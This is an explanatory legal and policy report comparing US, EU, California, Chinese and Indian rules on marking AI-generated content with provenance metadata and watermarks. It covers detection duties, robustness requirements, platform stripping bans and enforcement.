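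Who enforces the law affects how easy it is to prove knowledge. McGucken argued that it was unfair to make him prove what Shutterstock knew when the company had the evidence. The Second Circuit disagreed, holding that he still needed specific facts once Shutterstock had explained its practice. A regulator with the power to demand internal documents could investigate before bringing a case. It also wouldn't need to find a viewer with a concrete injury, which would avoid much of the dispute over standing.

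None of this would do much about individuals who strip labels to deceive. Their intent should be easy to prove, because running a watermark-removal program is a deliberate act, but finding them is harder. Mango knew whom to sue because the altered picture appeared in a BuzzFeed article, but a fake from an anonymous account may give investigators no leads.

### The COPIED Act

A bill in Congress would set rules for provenance information separately from copyright. Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act, or COPIED Act, in July 2024 and again in April 2025. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help develop standards for provenance information, watermarks and the detection of synthetic media. Companies that offer AI generators would have to let users attach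 provenance information to the content those users create.

The bill would forbid anyone to knowingly remove provenance information in order to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. Liability would therefore depend on deception instead of infringement. Deception is much closer to the harm a deepfake does, but the rule might not cover a political fake with no commercial purpose. Large platforms could not remove provenance information, or separate it from the content so that users can't see it, for any reason except security research.

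A photographer in McGucken's position would have a far stronger case under the platform rule, because she wouldn't need to prove what the company knew or intended. Platforms could reasonably object that the rule leaves too little room for protecting privacy. The bill would also require companies to get the owner's consent before training AI on content that carries provenance information, which gives AI developers a reason to oppose it that is unrelated to labels.

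The COPIED Act has not become law. The 2025 version went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in early January 2027, when the new Congress takes over, unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its supporters would have to introduce it a third time.

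## The European Union's marking duty

The COPIED Act is still a bill, but the European Union already has a binding rule. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as California's labelling law. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers, which supply AI generators under their own names, to put a machine-readable mark on what the generators make. Deployers, which use generators professionally, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake.

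Most of the detail comes from two documents published in summer 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50, and the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists steps companies can promise to take to comply with it. The guidelines aren't binding, companies choose whether to sign the Code, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

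### What providers must mark

The marking duty covers images, video, audio and text. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer a generator in the EU, even for free. A company that offers somebody else's model in an app under its own brand also counts as a provider. It can rely on a mark that the model's developer adds, but it is responsible if that mark is missing or inadequate.

Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark. The European Commission considers a mark without a detector insufficient, so a watermark that only Midjourney can read, if one exists, doesn't satisfy the Act. The plain metadata that six services in the 2025 Maastricht survey relied on probably doesn't either. Under the guidelines, weak metadata is enough on its own only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle.

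Minor edits don't need a mark. The Commission's examples include removing dust spots and red-eye, blurring faces, correcting colours and colouring a black-and-white picture. Replacing a face does require a mark, and so does removing a person from a photograph if this changes the picture's meaning. The exemption for minor edits should spare many of the photographers who complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label, provided that software makers apply it. They may not, because marking every file an AI tool touches is easier than judging which edits are minor.

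Police tools that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt too. The guidelines also exclude computer code. They may exempt video game scenes that nobody records, if marking the scenes isn't feasible and players know that AI makes them.

### What deployers must disclose

The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as of people. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must visibly or audibly disclose that it is artificial, because a hidden watermark doesn't inform the audience. The disclosure rules are lighter for satire, fiction and art. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

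The disclosure has to reach people no later than their first exposure to the deepfake, and the Commission doesn't accept one hidden under layers of menus. An advertiser who relied on a note in a YouTube description would therefore be taking a risk. Deployers should also arrange for their labels to survive distribution, for example through contracts with the companies that show their work.

For hidden marks, the guidelines define "first exposure" as the moment when somebody decides to check a file and opens the detector. A viewer who never suspects the picture never reaches that moment. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and points out that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Ball complained on 5 October that most people couldn't access the detectors. Google opened its SynthID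 portal to everyone two days later, which answers part of that complaint, but people still have to think of using it.

### The two starting dates

Generators that entered the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to mark their output from the first day. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus gave generators already on the market until 2 December. Most of the popular generators qualified for this extension, so their output has needed a mark for only a few days. Deployers got no extra time and have had to disclose new deepfakes since August.

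Nobody has to mark files made before 2 August, so a deceiver can find many unmarked synthetic pictures online without generating any.

### The four requirements

Article 50 requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The guidelines explain each word, and existing marks show how a solution could fail:

| Requirement | Meaning in the guidelines | An example of failure |
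|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can detect the mark and recognise the provider's output as AI-made | A watermark with no public detector |
| Reliable | The detector correctly identifies unaltered files of every kind the generator makes | A watermark that works on photographs but not on logos |
| Robust | The detector still works after common edits and deliberate attacks | A C2PA manifest that disappears in a screenshot |
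| Interoperable | Marks and detectors work across different companies' systems | A detector that recognises only its owner's files |

Providers have to meet these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", and may take account of cost, the type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Without that limit, the robustness requirement might be impossible to meet, since removal attacks have defeated many watermarks. The Commission says that providers needn't adopt experimental methods, but must update theirs as accepted practice improves. Feasibility doesn't depend on a company's own resources, so a small developer can't argue that a standard technique is infeasible because its staff don't understand it.

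This standard is sensible but hard to enforce, because neither the Act nor the guidelines set the share of watermarks that must survive. A company's published results could help fill that gap. Google reported that SynthID-O survived 98% of severe combined edits, whereas Meta's preview detector missed more than half of the images that Reuters cropped heavily. If a finished product performed as badly as that preview, a regulator could use Google's figure as evidence that better marking was feasible. The provider could fairly reply that the two tests used different edits.

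### Two marks on every picture

According to the European Commission, six independent experts led the drafting of the Code from September 2025 to June 2026, with more than 187 participants. The experts concluded that no single kind of mark can yet meet all four requirements for content shared online, so companies that sign the Code promise to put two marks on images, video and audio.

The European Commission's Code calls for two kinds of mark. One is digitally signed metadata that records whether AI made or altered the file. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits this description. The other is an invisible watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short passages need none. Companies may also log or fingerprint their output, but neither method alone satisfies the Code.

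The Code judges the marks together. Suppose that signed metadata survives half of all uploads and the detector finds 90% of watermarks. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one mark works is

1 − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.95

or 95%. That is a useful gain over either mark alone. But someone who wants to deceive will discard the metadata on purpose, so in that case the file has only the 90% protection of its watermark, before any attack on the watermark itself. A company can replace the pair with a single technique if it can prove to regulators that the technique works at least as well.

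Signatories also promise their best efforts to retain existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI tools, so a labelled AI picture uploaded for retouching should keep its label. The promise doesn't cover watermarks, and the tool doesn't have to look for them. A user could therefore still get around it by uploading a screenshot of the picture, which would lack the original metadata.

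The Code has a similar gap on terms of use. Signatories' terms must forbid users to intentionally remove or tamper with metadata, but the Code doesn't require them to forbid removing the watermark. This seems odd, since the watermark is meant to survive when the metadata is gone. The Code does bar signatories from selling or promoting tools whose purpose is to defeat either kind of mark.

### Free detectors that work together

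Each signatory must provide free detection for every kind of mark it adds. If the public may see a generator's output, they must be able to use its detector. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators get free access to every signatory's detector with no limit on volume. Google's portal has a daily limit, so Google needs another way to give these groups access.

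The detector must, where possible, indicate which kind of mark it found. It must also let users download a signed result containing the file's hash and the time of the check, which a newspaper could keep as evidence of what it knew before publication. The service must delete the submitted file immediately afterwards, but may keep minimal records to prevent abuse.

Public access also helps attackers test their edits, so the Code encourages limits on request rates and requires good security where uncontrolled access could weaken the marks.

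At present, a viewer may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way to avoid this:

- a common access method, so that one service can send a file to several companies' detectors;
- a public "signpost" in the file that indicates which detector to use;
- a shared detector that any other signatory can join;
- another method that achieves comparable results.

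Google's portal already recognises four companies' files and could become the shared detector if Google opened it to every signatory. A signpost would need less cooperation, but an attacker could read it as easily as anyone else and might remove or forge it. The Code requires safeguards against misuse and forbids the new method from weakening the other watermarks. It leaves the design to the companies, which have two months left to settle it.

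### How companies test robustness

The Code divides ordinary damage into three groups. The first alters a file in place, as compression, added noise and screenshots do. The second shifts its contents, for instance by cropping, rotating or mirroring a picture or changing the pitch of a recording. The third takes the file out of digital form and back, for instance by printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen. Detection also has to work after a user blurs part of the picture, perhaps to hide a face.

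The wording is firmer for these edits than for attacks. Signatories must "ensure" that their marks are robust to typical processing, while for deliberate copying, removal and regeneration they must ensure that someone assesses how well the marks resist. The general requirement also covers attacks, as far as is technically feasible. But a company may well have complied if it tests its watermark against a program such as UnMarker, records a poor result and shows that nothing on the market does better.

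Companies test against the attacks they consider plausible and, until accepted benchmarks exist, use their own methods. They may bring in outside experts but don't have to. A regulator can demand their documents and access to their detectors, but the public can't, and the Code doesn't require companies to publish their error rates. This makes it hard for a fact-checker to know how far to trust a negative result.

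WITNESS wanted the second draft strengthened in four areas. One was public reporting, on which the final Code gives it very little. The Code does more to address its objections about privacy. WITNESS had complained that the part of the draft on signed metadata contained no privacy safeguards, and that the EU's data protection law wasn't enough because companies would disagree about what counts as personal data in a manifest. Under the final text, companies that add extra details are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, and they are encouraged to store it separately from the AI label. The text doesn't define what is sensitive, so the disagreement WITNESS predicted could still happen.

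WITNESS also wanted stronger protection for the provenance chain, the record of a file's sources and edits. The guidelines don't require providers to keep a full chain, and the Code makes most of this information optional. Signatories must keep existing metadata but don't have to record each new edit.

The fourth area was open-weight models, where the gap is much larger.

### Open-weight models

Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, so a company that offers a complete open-source image generator has to mark its output. But the guidelines treat a model's weights, when published alone under an open-source licence, as a component rather than a complete system, and Article 50 doesn't cover components. The duty begins when somebody builds an app or website on those weights.

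The Code encourages but doesn't require model developers to build in a watermark and make it easy for others to use. A signatory that releases a model under an open licence can't rewrite the licence to forbid removal of the marks, so it only has to say in the documentation that keeping them is good practice. The Code also relaxes the rules on protecting signing keys when software runs on a user's own computer. This is realistic because the user controls the machine, but someone who extracted such a key could sign a real photograph as AI-made.

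If a hobbyist downloads the weights and runs them at home, perhaps nobody has to mark the result, because the developer released only a component and the hobbyist is acting privately. WITNESS warned the drafters about this case, but the final Code doesn't close the gap.

### Platforms that strip marks

A platform that only hosts other people's posts is neither a provider nor a deployer, and it doesn't breach Article 50 by deleting the marks on those posts. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve the marks, and the Code only encourages signatories that run platforms to keep metadata. Meta, for example, must mark the pictures that Muse Image makes, but Article 50 doesn't stop Instagram from discarding the marks when somebody uploads those pictures.

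The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the more likely source of a duty. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, such as damage to elections, and take reasonable measures against them. Its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on deepfakes. The guidelines add that providers' hidden marks can help these platforms find and label AI content.

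This is far from a ban on stripping. To penalise a platform, the Commission would have to show that the platform's measures as a whole were inadequate for the risk, and one missing manifest wouldn't prove that. A platform would have a fairly good defence if it read the mark, labelled the post and then deleted the metadata. Its defence would be weaker if it discarded marks without reading them, particularly now that providers must supply detectors. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage for breaching Article 50. Smaller platforms don't have these risk duties.

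A label doesn't protect illegal content either. If someone reports a deepfake as child abuse material or a breach of copyright, the platform has to judge it under the relevant law, even if it's labelled.

### People who remove marks

Article 50 contains no general ban on removing a mark. An advertising agency could lose a picture's metadata during editing and still comply, as long as it told viewers that the picture was a deepfake.

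The Act exempts "purely personal, non-professional" use from the duty to disclose deepfakes. The guidelines give the example of deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from their posts is acting professionally and has to disclose any deepfakes in them, as does anyone working on behalf of a business or other organisation. An unpaid person who makes a fake picture of a flood to embarrass the government may be exempt, however many people see it.

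If the enthusiast made the picture with a signatory's generator and deleted its metadata, they probably broke the company's terms of use, and the company could close their account if it found out. Someone who downloaded the picture from a social network and then deleted its metadata may never have accepted those terms. The exemption in the AI Act doesn't affect other laws, so national laws on fraud, defamation or intimate images can still apply to what a person does with a fake.

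It is less clear whether the duty covers the makers of removal tools. A program that rebuilds a picture with a diffusion model uses AI to alter an image, so its maker might be a provider with a duty to mark the output. But such a program is meant to keep the picture looking the same, and Article 50 exempts tools that don't substantially alter what the user puts in. A court could reasonably deny that exemption to a tool for defeating the law, but the text is open to either reading.

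### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 266 signatories, of which 103 signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. These totals are less useful than the individual names, because the providers' list includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council as well as companies that make popular generators. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs, Anthropic and Mistral have signed as providers.

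Google announced on 24 July, nine days before the duty began, that it would sign the Code, and Massin presented the decision as a continuation of the company's work on C2PA and SynthID. Google had already built both layers that the Code requires, so signing probably required less new work from it than from a company starting with plain metadata.

Midjourney, xAI, Stability AI, Runway, ElevenLabs, Adobe, Amazon, Apple and TikTok are not on the list, but that doesn't put them in breach. Adobe already attaches signed metadata to the output of its generative tools, and Apple and ElevenLabs have adopted SynthID. Midjourney's absence is more worrying, because outside testers had found neither credentials nor a known watermark on its pictures as late as August.

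Signing the Code has practical advantages. The European Commission has approved it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce fines for those that made an effort. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate, perhaps to several national authorities, and can expect more requests for information. The guidelines suggest that these companies compare their measures with the Code's, which makes the voluntary Code a benchmark for them too.

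### Who enforces Article 50

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies, so an app developer with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Regulators can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall its system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Losing the European market might deter a small developer more than the fine.

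*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum fine of 7% applies to a separate ban, which also took effect on 2 December, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Some reports have mistakenly quoted that figure for unmarked output.

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other providers and nearly all deployers. Their job is harder because it includes the many small apps that mostly left their images unmarked in the Maastricht survey.

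Many EU governments were slow to prepare for the marking duty. They had to choose their national authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Poland's new AI office, which can inspect and fine companies, began work on 28 October, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article also reports that common technical standards for marking are still unfinished.

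Anyone may complain about a suspected breach and, unlike a claimant in an American court, need not prove that they were personally harmed. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the AI Office has opened a public complaints tool for cases within its remit. Journalists and researchers who test generators could use it to file their findings as formal complaints.

As of 5 December 2026, no authority appears to have announced an investigation or a fine under Article 50. According to the consultancy Nemko Digital, the first reported enforcement step under the AI Act was to send AI laboratories requests about security. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had already opened a formal investigation into risks from generative AI in January, under another of its digital laws. The lack of cases about hidden marks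 is not yet a sign of leniency, since most large generators had no duty to add them until 2 December. Deployers have had to disclose their deepfakes for four months, so the lack of cases against them more likely reflects how few national authorities were ready.

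## California's AI Transparency Act

From 1 January 2027, the California AI Transparency Act will forbid large platforms from knowingly deleting the labels on their users' posts. Article 50 doesn't stop social networks from doing this. The Act has applied to the makers of AI generators since 2 August 2026, and will later cover websites that host downloadable models and companies that make cameras and phones.

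### How the law grew

The Act began as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), which applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. Lawmakers first set it to take effect in January 2026, then moved the date to August to match the EU's. State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, called the coordination between the two governments unprecedented, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026).

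A year later, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers. An analysis for the final vote, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes a three-step plan to label AI content "fake", label camera recordings "real", and have platforms show both labels. Under the statute itself, the labels record only how somebody made a file. The words "fake" and "real" overstate this, because AI can illustrate a true story and a camera can record a staged scene.

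On 30 September 2026, the governor signed two more bills. SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the rules for generators. It did not amend the section on platforms, but it changed the definition of "provenance data", which that section uses. AB 2713 rewrote the platform section, so in January platforms will have to follow the new wording instead of the 2025 version.

| Bill | Signed | Main effect | Starts |
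|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | September 2024 | Hidden labels and free detectors for large generators | 2 August 2026 |
| AB 853 | October 2025 | Duties for platforms, hosting sites and camera makers | 2027 and 2028 |
| SB 1000 | September 2026 | Covers generators of any size, drops the visible label | At once |
| AB 2713 | September 2026 | Rewrites the duties of platforms | 1 January 2027 |

### What the makers of generators must do

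Anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in California is now a "covered provider", no matter how few users the generator has. SB 1000 took effect the day the governor signed it, so small developers had no time to prepare.

Providers must put a latent disclosure, a hidden label that software can read, in every image, video or sound recording their generator creates or alters. Minor modifications such as cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count. The label must give:

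- the provider's name;
- the generator's name and version;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the generator created the content or altered it.

The label can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that does. This suits watermarks, which hold little data.

As far as is technically feasible, the label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and must comply or work with widely recognised industry standards. A provider that relied on a plain metadata field would struggle to show that it was extraordinarily difficult to remove. A C2PA manifest follows a recognised standard but is also easy to remove, while a good watermark is durable but may not work with any standard. A provider is therefore safest using both, as the European Code requires of its signatories, though California doesn't require two marks.

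Until September, providers also had to offer users the option of a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The German experiment on Instagram users gives that worry some support, although the effect was small. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to dropping the requirement because a visible label is the quickest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from. That is true, but the label was optional for users, and someone planning to deceive people would have declined it. Viewers now depend almost entirely on platforms to show them what the hidden label contains.

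Providers must also offer a free verification tool that checks for their own labels, or direct users to another company's tool that can read them. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and to run the tool without visiting the provider's website, for instance through their own software. The tool must not reveal personal information it finds in a file unless the person concerned has agreed.

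Google's SynthID portal may conflict with these rules because it bans automated bulk checking and requires an account. The Act forbids providers from demanding more personal information than is strictly necessary, but it allows reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse. Google could argue that requiring an account stops attackers from testing thousands of edits. Google may also offer another means of access that complies.

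The Act exempts services that offer only video games without user-generated content. SB 1000 removed a similar exemption for film, television and streaming services (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Assistive technology is exempt until 2029. Disability Rights California had pointed out that some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voices, and that a label could misrepresent their words as synthetic and reveal their disability. A company that falsely describes its generator as assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 a day.

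### Customers who switch the marking off

Many apps run on a model that their owners license from another company. The Act sets out what happens if such an owner disables the label:

1. The provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies.
2. Within 72 hours, the provider either ends the licence or notifies the licensee of the breach.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the label or stop using the system, and to report which it did.
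4. If no report arrives, or the licensee admits doing neither, the provider reports it to California's Attorney General.

If the provider and the licensee both take all the time the law allows, the unmarked app can run for a week after the provider discovers the problem. That is fairly quick by legal standards, but the provider doesn't have to look for breaches, so it may never discover the problem. A provider that ends the licence doesn't have to tell the Attorney General either, and a former customer with its own copy of the model could keep using it illegally without the state finding out.

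These steps work best when the provider runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer. They do little about open-weight models, whose developers usually don't know who has downloaded them. A developer can put a notice of the law in the licence, but can't identify someone who deletes the watermarking step at home until that person attracts attention.

### The ban on stripping by platforms

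A "large online platform" is a social network, file-sharing service, search engine or mass messaging service with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service qualifies if people can send content to more than 100 users at once. From January, these platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute, show users what it contains and let them inspect it. The ban on stripping reads:

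> "A large online platform shall not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip"

The rest of the sentence protects "system provenance data" and digital signatures. System provenance data describes the device or software that made a file, or the file's authenticity, and can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. A platform can therefore delete a photo's location but has to keep the statement that AI made it, which is a sensible exception for privacy. Signatures are harder because the Act protects them without exception, even those that identify a person. The clause that spares platforms from keeping personal information applies to the duties to detect and display, and doesn't mention the ban. A platform that removes a photojournalist's signature to protect her could therefore be breaking the law.

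The Act doesn't define "knowingly." A platform could claim it didn't know that a particular upload carried a label, but the duty to detect labels largely defeats this argument. The platform's software should already have found the manifest by the time it makes smaller copies of the upload. If the platform never checked, it has broken the detection rule, which carries the same penalty.

Some unintentional failures would remain. In March, Pinterest's software could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's more complex ones. A platform with that fault wouldn't knowingly strip Google's labels, but it would fail to detect them, and the detection rule has no exception for cases where detection is technically infeasible.

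A platform that makes smaller copies of an OpenAI picture can keep a valid label by signing a new manifest for each copy. C2PA lets the new manifest include the old one, with OpenAI's signature. TikTok already writes a C2PA label into the files that users download, so a large rival would have difficulty claiming that keeping labels is not technically feasible.

TikTok's own method might not comply, however. A platform that writes a new label and discards the generator's original signature has arguably stripped a digital signature. It is also unclear whether a platform could serve copies without the manifest and keep the manifest on a separate page. Users could inspect it there, but the copies they see would no longer contain it. The Act doesn't specify whether cost affects feasibility, so a court will probably have to decide.

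Platforms' duties cover only provenance data that follows, or is compatible with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's standard and IPTC's code for AI-made media are the obvious candidates. A platform might argue that C2PA's standard is not widely adopted because its manifests are still rare on the web, but that argument would be awkward for Google or Meta, which help run the coalition behind it.

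SynthID probably doesn't qualify, because it is Google's own design and no standards body has adopted it. A platform could therefore apparently ignore the watermark in a screenshot of a Gemini picture, even if no other label is left. AB 2713 may help, because it covers provenance data "otherwise associated with" a file as well as data inside it. This could include a stored manifest that a watermark links to, though a watermark that only identifies a picture as made by Google AI doesn't link to one.

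AB 2713 improved the ban by extending it to downloads, so a platform can't keep a label on its own site but delete it from the copy a user saves. The 2025 version would have let platforms meet the inspection rule by offering downloads of posts with their labels attached. Copyright owners feared piracy, according to committee analyses on CalMatters, and platforms may now offer a download of the label alone. The label must be in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, which should also make forgery harder.

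A late amendment to AB 2713 narrowed the display rule. An earlier draft required platforms to indicate reliably whether AI had made a post. The final text requires them to indicate whether the post's provenance data identifies it as AI-made. Platforms can do this, but they don't have to warn users about a fake that arrives without a label.

### Hosting sites and camera makers

From 1 January 2027, a website that lets Californians download a generator's code or weights may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't place the required labels. This goes further than the EU's Article 50, which doesn't cover open-source weights published alone. The rule applies most obviously to Hugging Face, which hosts popular models whose output the Maastricht researchers found to be unmarked.

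The word "knowingly" may protect a host that has never tested a model, but that protection would not last long after someone sent it the test results. The rule has no exemption for models published before 2027, so old ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 could become a problem for hosts.

The Act is less clear about which generators count as "placing" labels. It requires the label to be hard to remove from a picture, but doesn't require the software that adds the label to be hard to remove from the generator. Hosts could therefore insist on watermarking software and still distribute models from which anyone can remove it in a minute. They could instead demand watermarks trained into the weights, but researchers have removed those too.

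Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028 must add a hidden label by default, giving the maker's name, the model and the time. Manufacturers must let users turn the label off. These requirements apply only as far as they are technically feasible and compliant with widely adopted specifications. Existing devices are exempt, so unlabelled real photographs will remain common for years.

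The legislature's analysts favoured this rule because there are few manufacturers to supervise, whereas anyone can release a generator. The technology industry objected that the rule would raise prices for little demonstrated benefit. Nikon's experience also suggests that forgers gain more from a faulty camera as people come to trust camera labels, yet the Act doesn't require manufacturers to withdraw compromised certificates or tell viewers about them.

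### Penalties and enforcement

The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees. For providers, platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation. One breach that lasts 30 days therefore costs

30 × $5,000 = $150,000

and a full year costs $1,825,000. A social network with billions in revenue could treat that as a minor expense. The same sum could ruin a small developer. An app with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000 under Article 50, and in California it would owe about as much after two weeks.

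A plaintiff could argue that each type of breach counts separately. If a platform fails to detect labels, fails to show them and strips them, a court might find three violations a day, or about $5.5 million in penalties a year. Counting every stripped file would produce enormous totals, but the daily rule suggests that legislators meant violations to be counted by the day. That rule doesn't cover hosting sites, so it is not yet clear whether a host owes $5,000 per model, per download or for the whole breach.

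It is unclear whether anyone has yet filed a case under the Act. SB 1000 requires courts to dismiss any suit that began before it took effect if the conduct is no longer illegal, which protects a company that failed to offer visible labels in August. Some companies could still be sued, such as those that appeared to have no public detector when Indicator checked in August.

The state may not have many lawyers to enforce the Act. When the legislature considered AB 853, California's Department of Justice said it would need two more attorneys, an analyst and a legal secretary, and that its budget couldn't cover the cost. Local government lawyers could help. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of AI "nudification" sites in 2024, before the Act existed.

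### Removal tools remain legal

The Act doesn't forbid individuals to remove labels or anyone to sell them software that does it. California considered banning such tools at least twice. In 2024, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks proposed AB 3211, a much broader labelling law. Its June draft would have forbidden companies to offer any tool "designed to remove watermarks from synthetic content", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). The draft also proposed penalties of up to $1 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater, and would have required platforms to label files with no readable history as "unknown provenance".

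Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported AB 3211, KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports, but the Senate never voted on it. A senator had it moved to the inactive file on 31 August, the last step recorded in CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). Wicks followed it with AB 853 the next year. A July 2025 draft banned tools whose primary purpose was to remove labels, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the signed law does not include that ban.

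A ban would have been hard to apply to people like the UnMarker researchers, who published their code to show that watermarks are weak. Without an exception for research, it could have stopped outsiders from testing the companies' claims. It also couldn't have covered screenshots or ordinary editors, which remove manifests without being designed to. But it would have given the state a case against businesses that openly sell watermark removal, and those businesses are easier to find than their customers.

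The existing Act might still apply to some of them. As under the EU's rules, the maker of a program that removes watermarks with a diffusion model might have to label the program's output. The maker might reply that "denoising", which is how diffusion models work, is on the list of minor modifications. The term there seems to refer to removing noise from sound recordings, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

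### Challenges under federal law

Federal courts have blocked two of California's laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to block some deceptive election content and label other content as false, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). AB 2839 restricted people who distributed such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In 2025, a federal trial judge held that Section 230 barred AB 2655 and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

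Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The Transparency Act is less vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge than AB 2655 was, because platforms don't have to remove anything or decide whether a post is true. But they must inspect users' posts and attach information to them, and AB 2655 also involved labels. The ban on stripping should be easier to defend, since it concerns what the platform's own software does to a file. Platforms could respond that courts have long treated altering users' content as a normal function of a publisher, and that deleting metadata is an alteration.

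AB 853 lets the rest of the law survive if a court strikes down one part, but the parts depend on each other. Without the duty to detect labels, it would be much harder to prove that a platform had knowingly stripped them.

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, and judges disagree about how far this extends beyond advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Disclosing a generator's name and version doesn't require such opinions. The late change to AB 2713 also helps against a compelled-speech challenge, because a platform only has to report what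 a file's record contains and doesn't have to confirm that it is accurate. Satirists have weaker grounds for objection than under AB 2839, because they don't have to caption their work.

The rule for hosting sites looks more vulnerable. Federal courts have treated source code as speech, and this rule stops a website from publishing code because of what the code fails to do. California would argue that it is regulating how a product works, not the ideas its code expresses. A ban on removal tools would have faced much the same dispute.

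The federal government could also try to override the Act. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid agency rule, or a court ruling.

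Losing the rules for generators would matter less than losing the ban on stripping. Companies that also operate in Europe have to mark their output there anyway, but European law has no close equivalent to the ban, and without it American platforms would again be free to discard the marks.

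## Chinese and Indian bans on removing labels

California considered banning label-removal tools but dropped the idea. China has banned them since 1 September 2025 and also forbids individuals to remove labels. India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, are aimed at platforms. Platforms must not let users remove labels, and they can lose their legal protection if they knowingly leave AI content unlabelled. In both countries, people who post AI content on a large platform must declare it, even if they made it at home with an open-weight model. A European who posts such content in a private capacity may have no such duty.

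### China's two labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025. The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They build on China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which already banned deleting labels, according to an analysis by Asia Growth Partners.

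Companies that offer AI generators to the public must add a label that people can see or hear. A mandatory technical standard, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, sets the label's size and position. On a picture, the label must state that AI generated or synthesised the content and sit at an edge or corner. Its height must be at least 5% of the picture's shortest side, or about 51 pixels on a 1,024-pixel square. A video must show the label for at least two seconds from its opening frame. A sound recording can carry a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI", which is short-long, short-short.

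Like other visible labels, these are easy to crop or trim off.

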